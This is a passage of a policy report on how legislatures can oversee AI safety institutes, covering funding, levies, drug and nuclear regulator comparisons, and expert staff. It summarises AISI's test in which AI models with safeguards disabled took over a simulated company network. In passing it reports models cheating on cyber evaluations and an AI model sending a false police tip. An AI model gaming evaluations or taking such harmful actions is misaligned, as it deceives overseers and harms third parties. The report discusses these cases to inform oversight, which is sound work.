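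| Findings unresolved at release | The number of serious findings for each developer, and how long each has been open | The nature of each finding and the company's reply, but no working method of attack |
| Publications delayed | The number, the length of each delay, and whether a company, a minister or the institute asked for it | The subject of each publication, the changes requested and the reasons |

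In a hypothetical entry, a developer gave the institute a model 12 days before release, with the safeguards off for four of those days. Testers reported six serious faults, two of which remained when the model was released, and the company asked for a 30-day delay in publishing the results. None of this would help an attacker much. A committee could ask the company why it released the model with two of the faults unfixed, and ask the institute whether 12 days was enough.

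Developers would object that such figures mislead, because testers who have more time find more faults. A company that allowed extensive testing could look worse than one that allowed a single afternoon. The number of findings should therefore appear beside the days of testing, and refusals should have their own row so that a company can't get a clean record by refusing to take part.

The row on delays would cover governments as well as companies, so it would have had to include the Trump administration's halt to CAISI's publications in June 2026.

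Officials would be tempted to move awkward items into the annex. The duty could require them to give a written reason each time, state in the public report how many items they had moved, and review each one after six months. They would also have to enter a zero when they had nothing to report, so that readers would not assume a missing figure meant zero. The National Audit Office or the Government Accountability Office could check a sample of entries against the institute's records.

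In Congress, the annex could go to the House science and Senate commerce committees, with copies to the two intelligence committees. Britain has no obvious recipient. The Intelligence and Security Committee has the secure arrangements, but its remit centres on the intelligence agencies. The business committee follows AISI closely but has no formal remit over the Cabinet Office. Parliament could let a few members of the business committee read the annex on secure premises with a cleared adviser they choose, so that, unlike Rockefeller, they could take advice on what they read.

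## Who should pay for the institute?

An institute can report to legislators only on tests it can afford to run. Taxpayers fund both AISI and CAISI, but a government could also charge developers a levy, bill them for each test, or accept free use of their models. Each source gives someone influence over the institute, though not always the party that pays.

### What the two institutes receive

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount was a maximum, though. The statement accompanying the funding deal, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. The centre, which tests frontier models, therefore had no guaranteed minimum of its own.

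Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and that since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment. Any money CAISI has to repay will come out of later budgets.

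DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The £66 million that AISI gives as its annual budget is therefore last year's figure. The £240 million in Mint's *AI oversight* is the total for the four £60 million years. These are planned amounts, not audited spending, and DSIT warned that the final accounts might differ.

The October 2026 Budget then gave AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years the money covers. If ministers spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

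Published comparisons of the two institutes disagree. Transformer gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press story on WSOC-TV (2026) gives CAISI about an eighth of AISI's. Neither shows its working, but the difference probably comes from which year and which American money they counted. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the ratios are:

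| AISI budget | Against CAISI's $10 million appropriation | Against $15 million, with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million in 2025–26 ($89 million) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million in 2026–27 ($81 million) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

Eight is the better figure for the money each government has committed to this year's work without expecting it back. It leaves out the extra £120 million, so the gap will probably widen.

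### Why the House bill stopped at $20 million

H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Hardly anyone involved thought this was enough. Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, wanted $100 million. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said in his opening statement that the figure should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said later that she would have supported the increase. In July the president's science adviser told the committee that CAISI could use more resources.

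The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff and its own highly secure computers, would need $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year. Obernolte's $100 million is well within the annual range, but the bill's $20 million is less than a third of the lowest annual estimate.

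Transformer's sources blame the low figure on a rule that a bill may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. They say the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call and FedScoop both report that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. The ceiling would still explain why he gave up an amendment that the chairman and the senior Democrat both supported. It would also fit with Babin's warning against authorising CAISI in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

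Even an authorization of $100 million would only have permitted the spending, and Congress could still have appropriated less or nothing. While the science committee was voting to authorize a doubling of CAISI's funding, the House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would have cut NIST's main research account, excluding local projects, to $725 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI would have had to compete for a share of that smaller account.

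Neither bill had become law by early December. The federal government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending. The £120 million that AISI gained in October is worth more than everything H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI over six years.

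### Annual votes and longer plans

Congress gains considerable control by approving funding each year. The fiscal 2026 package included an instruction for NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, it would also stop agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding without congressional approval, and negotiators rejected cuts to NIST proposed by the White House. Guaranteed funding would have left the agency less exposed to those proposed cuts, but Congress would have had fewer occasions to give it instructions.

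The drawback is that CAISI cannot plan far ahead. A secure computing centre takes years to build, and a specialist deciding whether to leave a company for CAISI wants to know that the job will last. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends a multi-year appropriation with a separate budget line for the centre. It suggests that a NIST foundation might make up the difference if Congress did not provide enough. Such foundations normally raise private donations, and AI companies would be obvious donors, so Congress would need to decide whose money the foundation could accept.

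Britain has the longer plan but gives its legislature less say. Parliament approves spending each year in large blocks. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27* (2026) covers a request for £917.8 million of day-to-day spending and £15.2 billion of capital. AISI's £60 million is less than 0.4% of that total. Members who thought AISI was getting too little could not have voted for more, because only ministers can propose spending. They could have voted against the whole request, but that would not have given AISI more money. AISI's funding has also become harder to follow, because its budget has to move from the science department's accounts to the Cabinet Office's.

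The four-year plan does not bind ministers either. DSIT reserved the right to move research money between years and away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. It described £60 million a year as enough to maintain AISI's current operations, although this was 9% less than the year before. At 2% inflation, £60 million would buy about 6% less by the last year of the plan. The Chancellor then reversed the decline with one announcement. This left AISI better off, but ministers decided both the reduction and the increase.

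### Free use of the companies' models

The October Budget included a gift from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in model credits, which pay for use of their AI systems. HM Treasury says the credits are for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, not for AISI. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is putting £100 million into it, so the companies' contribution could be twice as large on paper. Their actual cost will be lower, because the companies presumably value the credits at the prices customers pay.

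A biosecurity laboratory can accept such a gift more easily than an institute that tests the donors' models. If AISI relied on free credits, a company could shrink AISI's testing programme by letting the credits run out, without refusing access. The donors' models would also be cheaper for researchers to study than those of a company that charged them.

Refusing all credits would be impractical because testers need to run a model thousands of times and unreleased models have no market price. METR, the non-profit evaluator, accepts free model access and credits from developers but not payment for its work. AISI could follow a similar rule and publish the value of what it receives from each company. It should also keep enough cash to buy the same amount of usage for any model on sale.

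Industry support for AISI's budget is harder to interpret. The British technology trade body techUK welcomes the £120 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026) and says it had asked for the money. Companies may want a well-funded institute because it finds faults they would rather fix early, or because they would rather face a tester without powers than a regulator. They could have both motives, and neither makes the extra money a bad idea.

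### What a levy would cost

Developers could easily afford to pay for the testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Obernolte's $100 million is 0.2% of that:

$100 million ÷ $50,000 million = 0.002, or 0.2%.

OpenAI takes in that much in less than 18 hours. AISI's planned £60 million would be about 0.16% of the same revenue, and CAISI's current appropriation 0.02%. If all the large developers shared the bill, each would pay less.

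How the government calculated the levy would matter more than its size. If it charged a fee for each test, the institute would earn more by testing more often, and companies could save money by declining tests while testing remained voluntary. A levy fixed at 0.2% of revenue would avoid both problems, but the institute's budget would then rise and fall with the companies' sales. The institute would lose income when customers deserted a faulty model, so it would have a financial interest in the model's success. The legislature could instead fix the total and divide it among companies by revenue, so that a company's bad year would change its share of the bill but not the institute's budget.

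Britain already has a similar charge. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom recovers the cost of its work from online services with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, although those earning less than £10 million from British users are exempt. Parliament could charge American AI developers in much the same way, without making AISI a regulator.

American bank regulation shows why companies should not be able to choose whom they pay. Before 2011, a bank could switch regulators by changing its type of charter, and its fees then went to the new regulator. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report. The regulator's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but their superiors repeatedly declined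 to take formal action. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the regulator two years later. Losing the bank, its largest payer, would have seriously reduced the regulator's income, though the fees may not have been the main reason for its leniency.

### When drug companies paid for reviews

The longest test of industry fees has been in American drug regulation. In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers, and companies commonly waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers in return for faster decisions.

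A company pays when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In fiscal 2026 an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and companies also pay yearly fees for drugs on the market. In return, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For most novel drugs, those periods start after a 60-day initial check. Congress must appropriate the fees each year, and the FDA may not collect them unless Congress keeps its own contribution above a floor that rises with inflation. That stops legislators from simply replacing public money with fees.

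Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and nearly half of its whole budget. The FDA could not easily do without them, but its authority to charge them expires every five years, and Congress has used that deadline to attach other reforms. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks, the renewal gave the FDA power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale.

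The renewal also lets companies negotiate the FDA's performance goals with the agency before the goals go to Congress. Members then find it hard to reopen the deal without risking the agency's income. In 2022 the renewal became law on the last day before the old authority ran out. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish minutes of the negotiations and consult patient and consumer groups, but those groups meet the agency separately and pay no fees.

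The current authority runs until the end of September 2027. The FDA held its first public meeting on the next renewal in July 2025 and began talks with industry that autumn. By law it must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, which leaves members about eight months to pass a bill.

Companies' money also determined which work the FDA could afford. For the first ten years, the law let the agency spend fees on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm after approval. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and removed most of it in 2007. AI developers might similarly offer to pay for quick tests before release and object to paying for research into faults that appear later.

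### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

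FDA staff challenged the study and pointed to errors in its data. A correction published the same year kept the main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other researchers, again found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

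Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 are less worrying. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the FDA's approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety rose from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000, a difference of a few drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access under the 1992 law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years.

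Both sets of findings could be right. The law may have done more good than harm overall while the deadlines made some decisions worse. The before-and-after comparison would barely show a problem that affected only the last-minute approvals, and it also reflects every other change in medicine since 1992. The deadline studies avoid the effect of those other changes, but drugs still under review near the deadline may have been harder cases from the start.

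*Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Carpenter and other colleagues, helps separate the effects of the fees from those of the deadlines. After controlling for the FDA's total resources, the study found that the source of the money made no significant difference to how quickly the agency reviewed drugs. Reviews were faster when there were more reviewers. The suspected harm comes from the deadlines, which companies obtained in exchange for their fees.

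AI companies would probably also want a testing deadline in exchange for a levy, since a month's delay to a launch costs them far more than a levy would. Time limits such as the 30 days in the June executive order show that governments may grant a deadline even without a fee. A deadline is tolerable if testers can report that they ran out of time, but it is more dangerous if everyone treats a model as having passed when the period ends.

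### How the nuclear regulator charges its industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its money from the companies it oversees, but those companies have much less say in the arrangement. In 1990 Congress first required the commission to recover nearly all its costs, and it rewrote the rules in a law signed in January 2019. Congress decides how much the commission may spend. The commission then divides the cost among the companies, charging more than $300 an hour for most work on a particular plant and more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Taxpayers pay for some work of general benefit.

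Companies can comment on the yearly fee rule, but they cannot withhold payment over an inspection they dislike. The commission can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that does not pay. AI developers do not hold such licences, so a government would have to collect an unpaid levy the way it collects a tax debt.

The commission still depends on the yearly vote. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that senators did not release their version of the bill that funds it until November 2026, well into the financial year. Industry can therefore take its complaints to Congress instead of the commission. Pete Domenici, the senator in charge of the commission's appropriation, later recounted in a book that in 1998 he threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it changed its approach to regulation. The commission soon adopted a new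 inspection system that the industry preferred. The old system had faults, but a legislature that sets a regulator's total budget can use that power to press for leniency as well as rigour.

### Choosing a funding rule

A levy on AI companies could make an institute more or less independent than annual funding votes by the legislature do, depending on who sets the total. If companies negotiate the total, as in drug regulation, they will ask for something in return, and legislators will learn of the deal late. If the legislature sets the total and divides it among companies by a published formula, the companies have less to bargain with. They also must not be able to reduce their payments by declining a test or switching to a more lenient tester.

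The restrictions on the money deserve as much attention as the amount. An institute should be able to spend it on research that no company requested and on testing models after their release. A budget fixed for several years would help, provided that ministers had to explain any cut during that period to the legislature. Congress already includes a similar rule, the 5% limit, in its annual spending bills, and Parliament could ask for the same notice about AISI.

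The sums are small enough for either government to pay from taxes, so the argument for a levy on companies is mainly that it would be fair, because they create the need for testing and can afford it. A levy would require a new law in either country. Legislators who pass one could also use it to secure access to unreleased models, because without that access even an institute with $100 million could test only products already on sale.

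## Can legislators judge what they are told?

Even if an institute were well funded and published everything it safely could, few legislators could judge its reports. For example, AISI was frank about the limits of its tests in its 1 December 2026 report on OpenAI's newest models, yet two careless readers could draw opposite conclusions from the report.

### How technical staff would read one AISI report

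In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI models tried to take control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

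Technical staff could correct legislators who misread AISI's test by asking about the conditions it was run under. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of those conditions. For example, one member might conclude that AI can now break into any company, while another might hear that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and decide that there was nothing to worry about.

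| Condition | Effect on the result | What staff would ask |
|---|---|---|
| AISI disabled the cyber safeguards | Shows what the model can do, not what a customer could get it to do | How long does it take to defeat the safeguards on the version OpenAI sells? |
| Protective software ran, but no security team was watching | Makes success easier | Would a competent team have noticed during a typical run of 15 hours? |
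| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems | Makes success easier | Has AISI repeated the test since it found the error? |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Could make success easier or harder | Which British organisations have networks like this? |
| No human helped the models | Probably understates what a skilled attacker could do with them | Will AISI measure that too? |

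The setup error matters a great deal because the models, though they had no login details, started with access that an outside attacker would first have had to gain. The test therefore measured only what they could do after getting in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

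Staff would also look at the number of runs. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the result is strong evidence of a high success rate but not of a perfect one. They would ask how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made, because twelve failures would make a success rate above about 22% unlikely, while three would make only rates above about 63% unlikely. They would also ask whether its attempts ended because they reached a spending limit, since AISI had found earlier in 2026 that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. AISI had also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so somebody should have checked how each run succeeded.

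The main statistical problem is that AISI used only one network, and more runs on it would not solve this. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but not what proportion of other networks it could defeat.

Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, and the longest run took nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. The cost estimate leaves out the cost of the computers that hosted the network.

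Comparisons with other tests need similar care. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network in three of ten attempts. The enormous apparent improvement since then is hard to interpret, because different companies made the models and AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". But AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI gives to a model that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when told only the goal. Both findings may be right, because the testers may mean different things by "hardened". A committee could ask each of them which defences it had in mind.

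Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, sensibly warned members against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

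Timing was also a problem for members. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and OpenAI launched it within about a week. Burnham received the findings before he spoke about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The committee chairs who questioned him that day did not have the report, which AISI published the next day. With a confidential copy and a day's help from technical staff, they could have asked him about it.

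### Police patrols and fire alarms

Close reading of this kind is a form of what McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called "police patrols", inspections that legislators start themselves. They contrasted these with "fire alarms", where a legislature gives citizens and organised groups the means to find out what an agency is doing, object to it, and take their complaint to the agency, a court or a member. They argue that legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody and still miss many troubling ones, whereas an alarm brings members a specific grievance and some credit for putting it right.

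Alarms work only if people know that something has happened to them. People know when the government refuses their benefit claim. But if AISI fails to notice that a model can help build a weapon, nobody outside the institute and the company is likely to know until somebody uses it.

Victims of AI incidents can also be slow to find out. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the co-founder of a security company, gives examples from 2026. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. The columnist says there were probably more than 80 incidents in training and testing, compared with roughly 30 that four developers had disclosed. His company sells protection against such incidents, so his count deserves some caution,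 but the delays are a serious problem for any oversight system that relies on complaints.

A company that complains about an institute will usually say that a test was too harsh, and it can help members act on the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008), who studied how individual members of Congress respond to alarms, argued that lobbyists make it easier for friendly legislators to intervene by supplying them with information and analysis. A committee without technical staff will especially welcome that help.

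### What former employees can add

Former employees are the main exception, since they know what happened inside a company and no longer work for it. In September 2024, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, described to a Senate subcommittee a security weakness that even an excellent test of GPT-4 would not have revealed. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

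In October 2026 former employees of AI companies told the Commons business committee about commercial pressures on safety work and questioned the industry's safety culture, according to the SCL summary of the committee's report. Their evidence helped members challenge the assurances that companies gave at the same hearing. But evidence about culture is hard to check, and former employees' knowledge quickly goes out of date. They cannot say, for example, whether a company properly tested a model built after they left.

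Members also have to decide whom to believe. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) use a formal model to argue that legislators can learn from someone who knows more than they do only if that person shares their interests or stands to lose something by misleading them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. His willingness to lose the shares was good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been mistaken.

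Legislators will miss a great deal if they hear only from people prepared to lose most of their savings. Since 2014, British law has protected workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an MP, but only on subjects that already fall under a regulator or another listed body, and no British body regulates frontier models. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some safety staff at the largest developers when they report a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities. Parliament could go further by protecting people who disclose AI safety information to select committees, including AISI staff who report that a manager or minister stopped a test.

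### Does expertise improve oversight?

Patrols are more common than the 1984 article implied. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that hearings have a sizeable effect on agency behaviour, although Congress is poorly organised to hold them.

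Neither finding isolates the effect of expert staff. The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower came closer in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), which covers presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff and resources, presidents issued more orders when Congress was hostile than when it was friendly. After Congress gained many more staff and resources, they issued fewer when it was hostile. One would expect this if capacity lets a legislature restrain the executive. But American government changed in many other ways in the 1940s, and the study measured the capacity of Congress as a whole, not its technical knowledge. Nobody has shown directly that a few engineers would make a committee better at overseeing an AI safety institute.

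### Experts who work for the legislature

The best-known attempt to give a legislature its own scientists was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. Its staff of about 140 wrote long studies and were responsible for the conclusions, but they took advice from outside panels that usually included people from the industries concerned.

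The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was willing to contradict the executive on technical questions. In 1988 it reported on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, which depended on an enormous amount of software that nobody could test under real conditions. OTA judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Members of Congress without technical training could understand that conclusion and question the Pentagon about it.

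OTA produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics said OTA was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. OTA cost about $22 million a year at the time, probably between $45 million and $50 million in today's money, or roughly half of what AISI spent in 2025–26. In 2019, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to revive OTA, but Congress left the money out of the final spending law. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it.

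A revived OTA would struggle to assess individual models, because many of the original OTA's studies took more than a year and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within months. It would be better suited to questions that stay relevant for longer, such as what a test of a simulated network can establish.

GAO, Congress's auditor, took over part of OTA's role and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so its staff could check CAISI's tests against the files. Its recent work on AI has mostly covered other subjects, such as a July 2025 report that selected agencies' reported uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. GAO is also vulnerable to Congress, which sets its budget. The House spending bill for fiscal 2026 would have cut that budget by nearly half, though the final law kept funding level.

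Westminster has a smaller body, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which mainly writes short briefings that outside experts review. Two, published in January 2025, covered AI in mental healthcare. They are good introductions for members, but the office does not audit anyone. The National Audit Office audits government bodies and can demand government documents, though it may not question the merits of a policy. Its work on AI supported a March 2025 report by the Public Accounts Committee, which found that departments had published only 33 records on the official register of algorithmic tools. Like GAO, it has mostly examined how government uses AI. Parliament could ask it to examine how AISI chooses, conducts and reports its tests.

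Select committees can also hire specialist advisers, often academics paid by the day. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised a House of Lords inquiry into language models in 2023 and 2024. An adviser can start within weeks and would be well qualified to prepare questions on a report like AISI's. But most advisers leave when the inquiry ends, and the next committee has to find its own.

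### The reactor safeguards committee

American nuclear regulation offers a way to make expert disagreement public. In June 1956 a committee of outside experts told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway, kept the experts' letter from the public, and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence.

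Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law, requiring it to review applications for reactor licences, and making its reports public. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the Detroit reactor's coolant, and the reactor partly melted down, injuring no one. The accident suggests that the experts' doubts deserved a hearing, though it does not prove that they had foreseen that particular fault.

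The committee still exists. It has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms and hold most of their meetings in public. They cannot block a licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to overrule them publicly. The commission also appoints them, which is a weakness. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the committee's staff and functions cut to the legal minimum, which exists only because of the 1957 act.

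Parliament or Congress could create a similar panel for AI testing and appoint some of its members. The panel would read an institute's full technical files, including any secret parts, and publish a short letter that most legislators could use, saying whether the evidence supported the conclusions. On Zero Energy, the panel might have written that AISI had good evidence of what the models could do inside a network, but had not yet shown that they could get in.

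### Several committees or one

At least five parliamentary committees dealt with frontier AI in the second half of 2026. The business committee questioned AISI, the science committee wrote to ministers, the Treasury Committee published its correspondence with the NCSC, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a regulator, and the Liaison Committee questioned Burnham. Five committees are harder for ministers to win over than one, and each knows something the others don't. But each has to learn how testing works, and a minister can give them slightly different answers without anyone noticing.

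Congress is debating whether to concentrate AI oversight in a single committee. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the committees and their subpoena powers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers but lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported one.

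A single committee could justify a permanent technical staff and build experience, but it could also become too fond of its subject, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Dividing oversight among many committees also has drawbacks. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks reported that the leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to reduce the number.

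A shared technical team would provide most of the benefit without a dispute over jurisdiction. It could serve every committee that asked, keep a record of what officials had told each of them, and point out contradictions. In the Commons, committees can already invite members of other committees to join their hearings, so the business committee need not question AISI alone.

House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with more than two dozen members. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why. This could be quick, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, and it would often be asking the company responsible for the incident to explain it.

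### Would the legislature's experts depend on the same companies?

Critics could object that every legislative expert would have the same problem as that caucus. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to, or hope to, and the developers have the evidence.

Parliament has experienced this dependence directly. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a first hearing on language models, held in September 2023 with four witnesses. They included Ian Hogarth, who led AISI's forerunner; the head of public policy at the developer Stability AI; and Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Lord Hall asked them to separate hype from reality "as you four know what you are talking about". The Stability AI witness said that attention to ever larger models overlooked a wave of innovation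 based on openly available ones, which his company offered. Lawrence, whose chair carries a developer's name, still criticised the industry, warning that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

The objection also overestimates how much inside knowledge the job requires. Building Zero Energy took rare skills, but a good statistician could ask about the number of runs, and someone who defends a hospital's computers could ask about the missing security team. Legislatures can recruit such people from universities, insurers and public services. They would need fewer than AISI does, because they would be checking tests rather than running them. Five specialists at an assumed £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £750,000 a year, or 1.25% of AISI's planned £60 million.

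Free help would be riskier than hiring experts. Congressional offices often use technical fellows paid by outside organisations. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with strong views on AI risk and ties to some developers, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. The fellows may have given excellent advice, but a committee that pays its own experts does not have to wonder whether a sponsor influenced them.

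The objection is strongest on access to evidence. In its April 2025 study of generative AI's environmental effects, GAO had to rely on estimates because companies generally did not report how much energy and water their systems used. Legislative experts would have the same trouble with a model that a developer had withheld from AISI. But if they had a right to see AISI's records, they could tell members which model was missing, what AISI had asked for and what the company had replied.

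## Is the greater danger the industry or the executive?

An expert with a right to see an institute's records could find out what companies had kept from it and what the government had told it to keep quiet. In the United States in 2026, the second was more urgent. Trump administration officials removed CAISI's incoming director in April and reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. Meanwhile, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was asking the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

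Many critics still regard the companies as the main threat to an institute's candour, since they own the evidence and can outbid the government for the people who understand it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, who asks what role government testing has if the largest companies also evaluate themselves or hire outsiders to do it. The question is fair because some companies have agreed to checks that do not need CAISI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in late September, promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

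### What happened to CAISI in 2026

Public documents and named spokespeople establish part of the record. The rest, including most of what is known about motives, comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but was out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over autonomous weapons. The Daily Signal reports that Burns was still joining when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. Neither account includes an official reason.

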